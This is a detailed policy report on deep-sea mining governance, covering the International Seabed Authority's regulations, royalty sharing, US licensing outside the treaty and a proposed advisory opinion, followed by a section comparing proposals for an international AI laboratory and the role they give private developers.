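The 46 countries that oppose the start of commercial mining make up more than a quarter of the Authority's members. Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo joined them at the July 2026 meetings. Some want a moratorium, others a "precautionary pause", and some in the wider campaign want a ban. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Deep-sea mining and the risks beneath the surface* (2026), supporters of a moratorium set three conditions for mining to begin. Peer-reviewed science must explain how deep-sea ecosystems work and would respond to commercial mining. There must also be credible evidence that mining can avoid irreversible harm, and verified evidence that it would benefit humanity as a whole, not mainly the companies.

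The 46 states are unlikely to obtain a formal moratorium soon, because the Assembly could not adopt one without the Council's recommendation. The Assembly's members have not even agreed that a general environmental policy is needed, though Chile had proposed one at three successive sessions by 2025. But any of the 46 that sits on the Council can delay the mining regulations, and France and Germany, which support a pause, will have seats in 2027.

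This helps to explain why the regulations matter so much to opponents of mining. Once the regulations exist, a single objection can no longer block mining, and the Council would find it very hard to reject a plan that the Commission recommended. But while opponents hold up the regulations, any company willing to apply without them can use the two-year rule. The strategy therefore depends on no company doing so, or on the Council rejecting the plan if one does.

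### Finish now or wait?

Japan argues that the Convention requires the regulations and that contractors need legal certainty. Nauru says that a moratorium has no basis in the treaties and that precaution does not permit an indefinite prohibition. China says that agreeing on the regulations is the most effective response to mining outside the treaty, because companies would then have a lawful way to mine. The United States, an observer, also wants the regulations finished promptly and warns that long delays create instability.

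The argument about mining outside the treaty has some merit, since a company cannot obtain a mining contract on settled terms in Kingston. But adopting regulations might not bring such a company back if the other route were still faster or cheaper. If the Council lowered its standards to compete, it would give up much of what the treaty system protects. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) quotes Alejandro Olivera, one of the group's scientists, objecting to handing the seabed "piecemeal to whichever company can move fastest and push hardest".

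The best argument for waiting is that mistakes would be hard to correct. Damage to a nodule field would last far longer than any contract, and a company with a signed contract would resist stricter limits. But waiting also holds back the science, because contractors collect most of the environmental data and many have slowed their work. If mining is paused until the science is sufficient, someone therefore has to pay for the research, or the science might never become sufficient.

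Finishing the regulations would not oblige the Council to approve a mine at once, since it could adopt strict limits and refuse applications that lacked the necessary evidence. Jamaica, which hosts the Authority and sponsors a contractor, wants regulations in place before any mining begins. Environmental groups there are pressing it to also support a moratorium.

### What a mine would pay

The 1994 Agreement left the Authority to set the royalties. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a financial model for the Authority, which Bombaka and Tippet describe as the bedrock of the discussions. Under the model's rates, a contractor would pay 2 per cent of the value of the metal for the first five years of commercial production and 6 per cent after that. These rates are about half or less of the plain charge in the 1982 Convention.

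Miners usually pay tax on their profits as well as royalties. A sponsor might exempt its contractor from tax to attract business, which would give that contractor an advantage over mines on land and over other seabed contractors. The proposed equalisation measure would remove this advantage. Suppose miners on land typically pay 40 per cent of their profits in royalties and taxes, and two seabed contractors each earn $500 million a year before paying either. Each owes the Authority $120 million in royalties. One also pays its sponsor $80 million in tax, so it pays 40 per cent in total. The other's sponsor charges no tax, so it pays only 24 per cent. Paying the Authority an extra $80 million would bring it up to 40 per cent.

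A sponsor would then have little reason to waive its taxes, since the company would still have to pay the money, but to the Authority. The Council made progress on the measure in March 2026, and the measure is no longer on the list of outstanding issues, although the Pew Charitable Trusts questioned its removal and Brazil thought the measure might need more work.

Members also disagree about whether contractors should pay for the environmental harm from mining. Some believe economists can estimate the cost, while others think it is too early to do so because so little is known about the ecosystems.

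### One mine, one year

Bombaka and Tippet used a 2023 academic study and a model built for the Authority to estimate that six mines at full capacity would sell $16.05 billion of metal a year, in 2018 dollars, or $2.675 billion each. At a rate of 6 per cent, each mine would pay roughly $160.5 million a year in royalties.

The Authority would cover its own costs first. The Assembly approved $30.7 million for 2027 and 2028 together, including $794,500 for the Enterprise. That is $15.35 million a year, or about $12 million in 2018 dollars. If the Authority then set aside a quarter of the royalties for developing countries that lose mineral exports, as Bombaka and Tippet assume, that would take another $40.1 million. The remaining $108.4 million is a little over one cent a year for every person on Earth. Divided equally among 172 members, it would give each about $630,000.

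The first five years would bring much less, because the rate would be 2 per cent and the mine would produce below capacity:

| Per year, in 2018 dollars | One mine, first five years | One mine, full capacity | Bombaka and Tippet: six mines, 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal sold | $1,850 million | $2,675 million | $16,050 million |
| Royalties to the Authority | $37 million | $160.5 million | $963 million |
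| Running costs | $12 million | $12 million | $13 million |
| Set aside for exporters on land | $9.25 million | $40.1 million | $240.75 million |
| Left to share | $15.75 million | $108.4 million | $709.25 million |
| Average for each of 172 members | $92,000 | $630,000 | $4.1 million |

The result depends heavily on metal prices. If the metal sold for half as much at full capacity, each member would receive about $280,000. The Authority's running costs would also be higher than today's, since it would have to inspect working mines. But the estimate leaves out any income from the equalisation measure because the published documents did not show how to include it. Bombaka and Tippet doubt that this income would change the order of magnitude.

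Their report is therefore more a critique based on figures from the Authority's advisers than a rival forecast. They emphasise that companies would keep 94 to 98 per cent of the revenue. This is weak evidence, as they partly concede, because companies must pay for ships, processing plants and crews out of their share. The small payments to states support their case better. Their timetable, with three mines opening in 2028, now looks far too early, but a later start would delay the payments without increasing them.

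### Dividing the proceeds

Dividing the royalties equally among states is the simplest method, but it would give Nauru, with 12,000 people, the same share as Nigeria, with more than 200 million. Studies for the Authority's Finance Committee have examined formulas based on population, national income and vulnerability. In 2025, the economist Dale Squires proposed weights that would move some of the money from richer states to poorer ones.

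Suppose three states share $10 million under a simplified formula of this kind, which multiplies each state's population in millions by 1 if it has a middle income and by 2 if it is poor. A middle-income state of 100 million people scores 100, a poor one of 20 million scores 40, and a poor island of 100,000 scores 0.2. They receive about $7.1 million, $2.9 million and $14,000. The island would have received $3.3 million under an equal division, so the decision to count people affects its share far more than the extra weight for poverty does.

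Bombaka and Tippet applied Squires's formula to their six mines. From 2036, Brazil would receive $23.6 million a year, Nigeria $19.2 million, the average African state $3.4 million and the average Pacific island state $468,000. Nauru would receive about $203,000, a twentieth of an equal share. Zambia's $2.8 million would be 0.014 per cent of its current national income. Bombaka and Tippet also compare the $31 million a year that the Marshall Islands earns from tuna licences with $11,000 from seabed mining, but the $11,000 is for the first years of production. By 2036 the seabed payment would be $111,000, still far less than the tuna income.

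States that sponsor contractors would receive more money than other members. Tonga would receive $485,000 a year from the shared royalties of six mines, while a single mine run by the contractor it sponsors might pay it about $6 million. Malawi and Uganda want a system that brings meaningful benefits to states that neither sponsor contractors nor hold contracts.

Countries that export the same metals could lose more than they gain. Oceans North, a conservation group, told the Council about a consultants' report that put losses to mining on land at $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed production, far more than the Authority's likely revenue. According to the report, South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in mining taxes. Bombaka and Tippet estimate Congo's share at $9.1 million. Buyers of metal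 would gain from lower prices, and the 1994 Agreement does not guarantee compensation for every loss. But compensating these countries fully would probably leave the Authority with nothing to share.

The Economic Planning Commission, which is meant to advise on this assistance, still has no members. The Council again failed to agree on how to elect them in July 2026, and the African Group expressed "profound regret".

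### A common heritage fund

Because each state's share would be so small, the Finance Committee has also considered keeping the money in a single fund. In 2025 the Assembly recommended developing the concept of a common heritage fund as one possible way to distribute the income. The fund would pay for research, training and technical cooperation, and would have a management board, a scientific committee and an audit body. It would receive only what remained after the Authority had paid for its administration, the Enterprise and assistance to exporters.

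The $108 million a year from the single mine could pay for large research expeditions or train many scientists, while a $630,000 share would make little difference to most national budgets. A fund could also direct help to the countries with the least capacity, instead of sending money to every government, including rich ones.

The main objection to a fund is that members would have to apply for revenue that belongs to them under the Convention, which the Pew Charitable Trusts pointed out could feel very different from receiving it as their own. States with experienced officials might also write better applications than those that need the money most. Bombaka and Tippet object that the proposals guarantee no minimum payment, so members would receive only what remained after other priorities. The Convention refers to "financial and other economic benefits" without ranking them, so it allows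 both kinds.

A mixed system could guarantee a small payment to the poorest members and put the rest into the fund. Jamaica, Costa Rica and Brazil want other options to remain open while work on the fund continues. The Finance Committee is due to give the Council a comparison of the fund and direct payments in 2027. Costa Rica and several other members want rules for sharing the money in place before anyone starts mining.

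## Mining under United States law, outside the treaty

A company that mined the Clarion-Clipperton Zone under an American permit would owe the Authority no royalties, and the Council could neither inspect the mine nor stop it. The United States has stayed outside the Convention since Reagan rejected its seabed rules in 1982. It therefore has no vote in the Authority and cannot get a contract from it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*. The United States relies on its own law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980.

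### The 1980 act

Congress passed the act while diplomats were still negotiating the Convention, and intended it as an interim law until a treaty took effect. One of the act's stated purposes is to "encourage the successful conclusion of a comprehensive Law of the Sea Treaty" that would define the common heritage principle in law. Because the Senate has never voted on the treaty, the United States still uses the interim law.

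Only American citizens can apply, but a company incorporated in the United States counts as a citizen, so a foreign firm can apply through an American subsidiary. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues two kinds of authorisation. An exploration licence lasts ten years and lets its holder survey a site and test equipment. A commercial recovery permit lasts twenty years, or longer if mining continues, and lets its holder extract and sell the nodules. It serves the same purpose as an exploitation contract from the Authority.

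Before issuing either one, NOAA must certify that the applicant has the money, the technical ability and an adequate plan. Certification does not authorise any work at sea. The act also bars work that would unreasonably interfere with other countries' freedoms on the high seas or would be likely to do significant harm to the environment. Anyone with a legal interest at stake can sue NOAA or a permit holder in the federal court in Washington, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

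The act does not claim any part of the seabed for the United States. A licence excludes other Americans and the nationals of "reciprocating states", which have similar laws and agreed to respect American licences. ASIL (2025) treats the act as part of this earlier system of mutual recognition. Germany, Japan, France and Britain have since joined the Convention, so an American licence now gives its holder little protection from foreign rivals.

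NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984. Their holders gave up two in the 1990s, and Lockheed Martin still holds the other two. CSIS's *Between Rocks and a Hard Place* notes that the company has shown little interest in them. NOAA has never issued a commercial recovery permit.

### Freedom of the high seas or exclusive mandate

The United States holds that anyone may mine the deep seabed, much as anyone may fish the high seas, with reasonable regard for the interests of other countries. Kim Doster, NOAA's communications director, set out this position in a statement to Alberts and Alegría. In June 2025 the United States told the parties to the Convention that the treaty's seabed rules do not bind it and are not customary law.

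The Authority's members answer that only the Authority can permit mining in the Area. Antsygina reports in *The ISA's Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties* that 39 of them and the African Group, which represents 49 countries, have reaffirmed this. A treaty does not bind a country that never joined it, so their argument has to rest on customary international law. A customary rule requires widespread and consistent practice by states that believe the law obliges them to act that way. More than 170 states accept the seabed rules, and many have put them into national law, but no international court has ruled that the ban on appropriating the Area is customary law.

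Even if a rule is customary international law, a state that has objected persistently since the rule was forming can be exempt. The United States would struggle to claim this exemption from the ban on owning the seabed, since it voted for the 1970 declaration and its own act makes no claim of ownership. It has objected much more consistently to the idea that miners need permission from an international body. The dispute therefore depends on what counts as appropriation.

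On a narrow reading, the rule bars only claims to the seabed itself. Antsygina cites Kraska and Rewatkar, who argue that the 1980 act avoids appropriation because it claims no sovereignty, ownership or exclusive rights. She also cites Wolfrum's view that the customary part of the common heritage principle "does not contain a moratorium" on national mining. Other scholars, including Nollkaemper and Dingwall, read the rule as a ban on any exploration or mining outside the Authority's system.

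The narrow reading avoids the unusual result of a treaty body gaining power over a country that deliberately stayed out of the treaty. But it is hard to apply to an actual mine. A permit that kept everyone else off a nodule field for twenty years would look much like a claim to the field, while a permit without that protection would leave the miner exposed to competitors. Under either permit, the miner would permanently remove the minerals.

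Critics of the American position can also point out that the United States signed the 1994 Agreement, and that a signatory generally must not defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. This argument has weakened after thirty years without a Senate vote.

### From the announcement to the December decision

The Metals Company announced its American plan in March 2025, just before the last day of a Council meeting in Kingston. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to speed up seabed mining in American waters and beyond national jurisdiction (S&P Global, 2025). According to ASIL, the order's paragraphs on international waters appear to have been added after the company lobbied for them.

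Within days the company's subsidiary, The Metals Company USA, applied for two exploration licences and one commercial recovery permit. Other firms followed. On 21 January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that a company could apply for a licence and a permit together. The subsidiary filed the first combined application the next day, and increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres.

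The new rule suits a company that has already explored its site under a contract with the Authority. The rule's defenders say NOAA can judge a project better when it sees the whole plan. The drawback is that NOAA may have to assess a mine before it has supervised any exploration there. NOAA also rejected complaints that the rule itself needed an environmental review.

NOAA has dealt with the applications separately. It began by certifying one for exploration only, the first certification under the 1980 act since Trump returned to office. On 30 September 2026 the Conservation Council for Hawaiʻi and the Center for Biological Diversity sued. According to the Center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), NOAA withheld the studies of environmental effects and the evidence that the company qualified for a licence, so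 the public could not comment properly. The lawsuit is about procedure, so if the groups win, NOAA might have to publish the documents and decide again, but the ruling would not settle whether the United States may license mining in the Area.

By late November, NOAA had not announced whether it would certify the combined application. It had planned to decide by the end of October, but told the company on 3 November that it needed until mid-December to review more than 1,600 public comments, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026). The December decision concerns only certification, though some news reports describe it as a ruling on the permit itself.

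If NOAA certifies the application, it would then prepare an environmental impact statement and invite more comments, according to *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), an article on the conservative news site PJ Media. The timetable has already slipped. Legal 500 reports that the company had expected the whole process to finish by the first quarter of 2027, but it now expects the permit before it commissions its collection system in the fourth quarter of that year. At an industry conference in Toyama, Japan, Erik Noble of NOAA promised the first certification for commercial recovery within two months and the first permit within twelve, according to *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a post by van Dyke, a supporter of the industry.

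The government is also leasing seabed in American waters, under a different law. In November 2026 a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres of it (Tomassoni 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Those leases do not conflict with the Authority's mandate, which covers only the seabed beyond national jurisdiction.

### Claims on the same ground

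Alberts and Alegría found that at least seven companies had filed about a dozen applications with NOAA since April 2025, nine of them apparently still active. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, companies have applied for or already hold rights under American law to roughly 600,000 square kilometres, about half the area under contract with the Authority. The American total includes rights that NOAA granted earlier, but companies filed most of the applications within the past year and a half, while the Authority has been issuing contracts for 25 years.

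Some of these areas overlap with one another, some with the Authority's contracts and some with the reserved areas. NOAA can settle a conflict between two American applicants. A conflict with one of the Authority's contractors is harder to settle, because the Seabed Disputes Chamber has no jurisdiction over the United States. A foreign contractor could perhaps sue in Washington under the 1980 act, but its own government may not accept that the act applies to the Area.

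Part of the combined application covers ground that The Metals Company's subsidiaries NORI and TOML are exploring under contract with the Authority. The same corporate group therefore holds exclusive rights from the Authority in that area and is asking the United States for permission to mine it. NORI is unlikely to object to a sister company entering its area. The Authority's inquiry into the two contractors, which the Chamber allowed to continue in July, may establish whether they helped with the American applications.

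The overlap with the reserved areas covers about 80,000 square kilometres, slightly more than a typical nodule contract area. If an American permit holder removed the nodules there, the Enterprise and developing countries would lose them permanently and receive nothing. Eden Charles, the Enterprise's interim director-general, asked the Assembly in July for advice on how to respond to these applications. He has no more standing in NOAA's process than any other objector.

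### What a firm gives up by leaving

The Authority's main attraction for a company is secure title. Its contractors hold exclusive rights that other members must respect, and once mining begins they will own the metal they recover. Article 137 of the Convention forbids members to recognise rights to minerals obtained outside the treaty system. If a ship carried nodules from an American-licensed mine to a refinery in Japan, a court there might have to find that the miner had no right to sell them. The refinery could lose the cargo, so it would want a discount or a guarantee, or would buy elsewhere.

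Banks and insurers would face the same uncertainty for longer. If there were a 10 per cent chance each year that a lawsuit, a port ban or the loss of an insurer would stop the mine, the chance of ten uninterrupted years would be only about 35 per cent. Clifford Chance's *The race to mine the seabed* (2026) warns investors that the two competing frameworks create uncertainty. But the company's shares rose 13 per cent on the morning it announced the December date, so some investors evidently think the American route is worth the risk.

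Equipment may limit the American applicants more than money does. The UiT post on the duty to ensure compliance points out that they do not have the technology to do the work themselves. NOAA's rules require only that they can reasonably expect to obtain it, and they mostly expect to get it from firms in countries that have joined the Convention. The post lists companies, ships and institutes from 18 such countries. American Deep Sea Minerals, for example, named four suitable ships, which fly the flags of the Bahamas, the Cook Islands and New Zealand.

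The Metals Company depends on Allseas, an offshore contractor with Swiss and Dutch ties, and on Allseas's ship *Hidden Gem*, which UiT lists under Malta. A shipowner can change a ship's flag fairly easily, but it is harder to change the nationality of the company that owns the ship and employs the engineers. The Metals Company also has a contract with Glencore, the Swiss commodity trader, and was still looking for processing plants, existing ones abroad or new ones in the United States.

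The American government could replace some of what a company loses. It could lend money, insure the project, support a refinery and buy the metal for defence. The Metals Company says it is in talks with federal agencies about funding for a processing plant. A company that shipped its nodules to an American refinery and sold the metal to American buyers would be much less exposed to Japanese or German courts. But the funding is not yet certain, and The Metals Company needs it. It had about $123 million available at the end of September and had used $19.4 million in its operations that quarter. At that rate the money would last about six quarters, and preparing to mine will cost more.

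The Authority's contractors also have secure rights to explore but cannot yet obtain a mining contract on known terms. A company with a powerful government behind it may reasonably prefer doubtful permission to mine soon over secure exploration rights and a longer wait to mine. The Metals Company is keeping both options open. Its American subsidiary is seeking a permit, while NORI keeps a contract that the Council has just extended to 2031.

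Companies that operate mainly in member states have stronger reasons to stay under the treaty, and state-owned contractors have the strongest. The Authority has the least influence over a private firm that can move its legal home and expects American support.

### The duty to keep nationals out

Member states can make it harder for companies to leave the treaty regime, and the Convention may require them to. Article 139 obliges every party to ensure that its nationals, and companies that it or its nationals effectively control, follow the seabed rules. This is the duty of due diligence that the Chamber explained in 2011. UiT argues that it applies to any party whose nationals take part in an American project, even if that party sponsors no one. On this reading, Canada would be in breach if it did nothing about The Metals Company, as would Switzerland and the Netherlands if they did nothing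 about Allseas.

Antsygina doubts that the drafters intended this. Elsewhere in the treaty, a state becomes responsible for a company by sponsoring it, and can then control the company through a contract and a certificate. A state that has sponsored nobody has no comparable means of control. Corporate law also treats a subsidiary as separate from its parent, so Canada would normally have no power to regulate an American company just because Canadians own it. Some countries would have to change the basis of their company law.

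The wording of Article 139 favours UiT, since it mentions nationality and control but not sponsorship. Antsygina's objection is strongest when a state would have to control foreign subsidiaries. It is much weaker when a party's own national supplies and runs the mining ship, because states routinely regulate what their own companies do abroad. The duty also requires only effort, as she acknowledges, so Canada would not have to guarantee the American subsidiary's conduct. It could, for instance, forbid the Canadian parent from providing staff, money or data.

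Article 139 covers only "activities in the Area", and the 2011 opinion excluded transport to land and processing there. The ban on recognising rights to the minerals in Article 137 might cover some of the rest:

| Part of the business | Duty to ensure compliance (Article 139) | Duty not to recognise rights (Article 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and lifting nodules | Covered | Covered |
| Supplying the ship, collector or engineers | Probably covered if essential to the mining | Less direct |
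| Lending and insurance | Disputed | Disputed |
| Shipping nodules to land and refining them | Excluded by the 2011 opinion | Possibly covered |
| Buying the metal | Outside the definition | Possibly covered |

Antsygina thinks that a broad duty not to recognise the minerals could make American-licensed mining commercially unviable by closing off insurance, ports, refineries and metal markets in member states. But the duty would require governments to legislate against their own banks and traders, and metal is hard to trace after a refinery has mixed it with metal from land. The duty would be easiest to enforce at the port, while the nodules are still identifiable.

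Few governments have passed such a law. UiT mentions statutes that prohibit unauthorised mining in the Area or make it a crime, but they predate the American applications. A government that acts alone risks a dispute with Washington, and its shipowners or refiners lose business to competitors in countries that do nothing. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for the others. Common rules would help, and so would an authoritative statement that the duty exists.

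### The proposed advisory opinion

In June 2026 Carvalho proposed that the Assembly ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion. Her note, the International Seabed Authority's *Consideration of a request for an advisory opinion* (2026), contained three draft questions on whether the ban on appropriating the Area and its resources has become customary law, what members must do to avoid recognising claims to the Area or the appropriation of its resources, and what they must do to avoid recognising rights to minerals recovered outside the treaty system.

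None of the questions names the United States or asks whether it is breaking the law. Antsygina regards this as deliberate. The Chamber can advise only on legal questions within the Assembly's or the Council's activities, and a ruling on a non-member's conduct might exceed its powers. The Authority asked about members' obligations, and the answers could still affect American-licensed mining through the companies and markets it depends on.

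The Assembly debated the proposal on 30 and 31 July and did not adopt it. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Norway and Jamaica considered the decision premature, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 30 July 2026* (2026). Members complained that they had been given too little time and that the Secretariat had not consulted them on an opinion that might define their obligations. The African Group, Germany, Indonesia, Greece and Romania supported a request in principle but wanted governments to work on the questions first.

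Russia supported the request, and China wanted to make it more direct. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) lists China's suggested questions, which include whether a non-party violates international law by acting alone in the Area and what the Authority may do about it. Argentina thought the existing questions might already be too broad. Opus Oceani, an observer, objected that the item isolated one country and should never have been on the agenda.

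The members agreed only that Malta would lead further work before the next session. Malta will compile their views without making recommendations or deciding whether the Assembly needs an opinion at all, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 31 July 2026* (2026).

Their caution is partly justified. If the Chamber found that the ban was not customary law, or adopted the narrow reading of appropriation, the United States could cite the opinion in its own defence. Antigua and Barbuda warned that an overly narrow opinion could undermine the Authority. A broad opinion could also burden members by obliging them to police insurers, ports and metal traders. Romania and the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition were concerned instead that governments might use the proceedings as an excuse to put off duties they already have.

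Delay also has a drawback. The Chamber took almost nine months to answer the Council's 2010 request. If the Assembly asked in July 2027 and the Chamber took as long, the opinion would arrive around April 2028, months after The Metals Company plans to start commissioning its collection system. The Council can also request an opinion, and it meets earlier, in March 2027.

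## Proposals for an international AI laboratory and the place they give private developers

The 1982 Convention gave private firms and an international mining company access to the same seabed. Anyone who proposes an international laboratory for advanced AI must also decide what role to give private companies, which already train the best AI models. The companies would have to stop training these models, work for the laboratory or continue alongside it.

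The proposed laboratory would belong to several states and develop AI itself. The most expensive step is the training run, in which developers feed a model vast amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Frontier models are the most capable models of the day. Many of the proposals also concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could do almost any economically useful task as well as a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) observed in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that in mid-2025 no international organisation was running a frontier project and no government was publicly known to be.

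Many of the proposals are called a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments built together. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name, for plans as different as a safety-testing institute and a joint project to build frontier models. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, lists questions his own version leaves open, including how far the project would absorb existing AI development rather than complement it.

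The role given to private developers distinguishes the proposals better than their names do. Some would give the laboratory a monopoly on frontier training, with companies as its contractors. Others would let companies continue under licence or regulation. An international body could also leave the training to companies and buy access to their models for countries that lack it. Or governments could do without a laboratory and encourage investors worldwide to buy shares in the companies.

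### The plan modelled on Intelsat

Intelsat was an intergovernmental organisation that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications system. Its members invested capital and at first voted in proportion to their use of the system. It became a private company in 2001.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses Intelsat as a precedent because the United States could have built the satellites alone and still took partners. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent under the first agreements. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent on top of the American share, so the Americans had to win over some of the Europeans. COMSAT, a private company set up by Congress, managed the system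 and hired other firms to build it through competitive contracts. By 1969 Intelsat covered every continent.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a plan on the precedent and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. The plan leaves Taiwan, which also makes such chips, out of the founding group to improve the chances of China joining later.

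The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries "in good standing", which agree not to train frontier models themselves, would share 10 per cent, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity. A simple majority would decide most matters, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company to hire, what values to build into the models, when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy.

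The United States could hold just over two-thirds of the votes if companies and individuals bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only shares that carry votes. It would then have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. The proposal also requires five other founders to agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty omits that condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft treaty, the allies would then have no veto.

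The plan also has physical safeguards, meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it succeeds. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut the centres down. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. These measures might protect the allies better than the votes would, but only if the technology works, and Forethought proposes splitting the weights only if that is feasible.

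The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, as contractors and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Runs of this size would make the contracts attractive and give the project a lead, which would let it slow down at dangerous moments. The project would own the models, though a major decision could transfer the rights to a company. Companies could also buy non-voting shares and receive profits. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaigner's proposal for a worldwide laboratory, would instead offer participating companies shares of revenue and long-term procurement agreements.

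A country that stayed out of the project but remained in good standing would receive cheap, restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI against its sovereignty, and part of the reserved 10 per cent. Half of that 10 per cent would be divided equally among these countries and half according to population. If the project distributed $100 billion in a year, and 190 countries with a total of 8 billion people qualified, each would get about $26 million from the equal half, and a country of 20 million people would get another $12.5 million. The United States would get $52 billion, but it would also have put up most of the capital. A country that trained frontier models without permission would get nothing and lose all AI-related trade with members.

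Like Intelsat's first agreements, these terms would be temporary, and new ones would have to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took the management away from COMSAT. Allies might therefore accept unequal terms at first. But they would be negotiating the new terms after AGI existed, when the United States might need their chips and talent much less than it had needed foreign ground stations in the 1960s.

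Forethought calls the plan tentative and worries that it could concentrate power or lead to worse decisions than well-regulated private development would. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an overview of this work, Forethought says it does not plan to continue most of this line of research.

### How complete the monopoly would be

The plan gives three versions of the ban on training outside the project. In the summary, members ban all outside frontier training. In the fuller proposal, they stop training frontier models for AI research and development. The draft treaty would still let members train models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (calculations) if the project approved and could verify that the model would not be able to automate much of that research. That threshold is about 50 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

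The third version is a licensing system. The reasoning behind it, from a companion note summarised in the overview, is that a project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. This would weaken the incentive to race and make industry more willing to cooperate, but the note's author doubts that restricting capabilities this selectively is technically possible.

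A drug company that wanted to train a large model of proteins could probably satisfy the project, but a company that wanted to train a better programming assistant might not, because programming is a large part of AI research as well as one of the main things that frontier companies sell. The project would also rule on applications from firms whose models might compete with its own. Critics raised the same objection to the Authority in 1982.

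Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO members and China have already capped the computing power used for training, and asks when they should relax the cap. One possible condition is that only a single global AI project may exceed it. His analysis suggests that this arrangement could fail if a state outside the agreement acquired enough chips to match the leaders, because members would then want to leave. He recommends a notice period of four months for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. A monopoly that members could leave so quickly would not last long unless they could keep chips away from outsiders.

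### A laboratory beside regulated companies

The closest proposal to an international laboratory working alongside licensed firms is Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes four institutions that could develop in stages. These include national regulation, under which each government would first require companies to report large training runs and assess their risks, and might later require its approval before a run could start. Regulators could also block the deployment of any model that failed independent tests. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would monitor the national systems. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only participating countries could import the most advanced chips in quantity.

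The fourth institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models on shared computers. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a partner country's contribution determined how much technology it received, which contracts its firms could bid for and how soon it got the aircraft. He also says the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. He thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has far more military uses than particle physics.

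This division of work keeps the regulator apart from the laboratory. It also lets a state decide separately whether to join the partnership and whether to accept international monitoring. A state that stayed out of the partnership could still buy chips as long as it accepted the monitoring.

Belfield doesn't seem to intend private frontier training to continue indefinitely. After a pilot project and a gradual increase in investment, the next phase is "Fold in remaining projects". He ranks the partnership against private and national projects, placing it first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding rivalry, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. Several of these advantages depend on bringing training runs together in one place under multiple governments. If companies kept racing outside the partnership, it would lose much of its claim to be safer.

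Whether private firms should keep developing AGI therefore depends on how dangerous one expects it to be. If AGI is an ordinary technology, even a very important one, competition lowers prices and speeds up improvement, and an international laboratory could be one more developer. If a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) could cause a catastrophe, the leading developer may need time to stop and test, and it would risk losing its lead if rivals were close behind. Bostrom sets out both positions without choosing between them. A monopoly would also be dangerous, because nobody would check its work or limit its power.

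*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project that would leave American and Chinese companies alone. "Bridge powers", its term for mid-sized economies such as those of Europe, would pool computers, researchers and data to train their own models. It estimates that in 2028 the leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, more than any one of these countries could keep spending. A country that did not join such a project would either depend on American or Chinese systems, which their owners could restrict or withdraw, or be weaker for doing without them. Public AI (2025) makes a similar case for an "Airbus for AI", a laboratory that governments and companies would run together.

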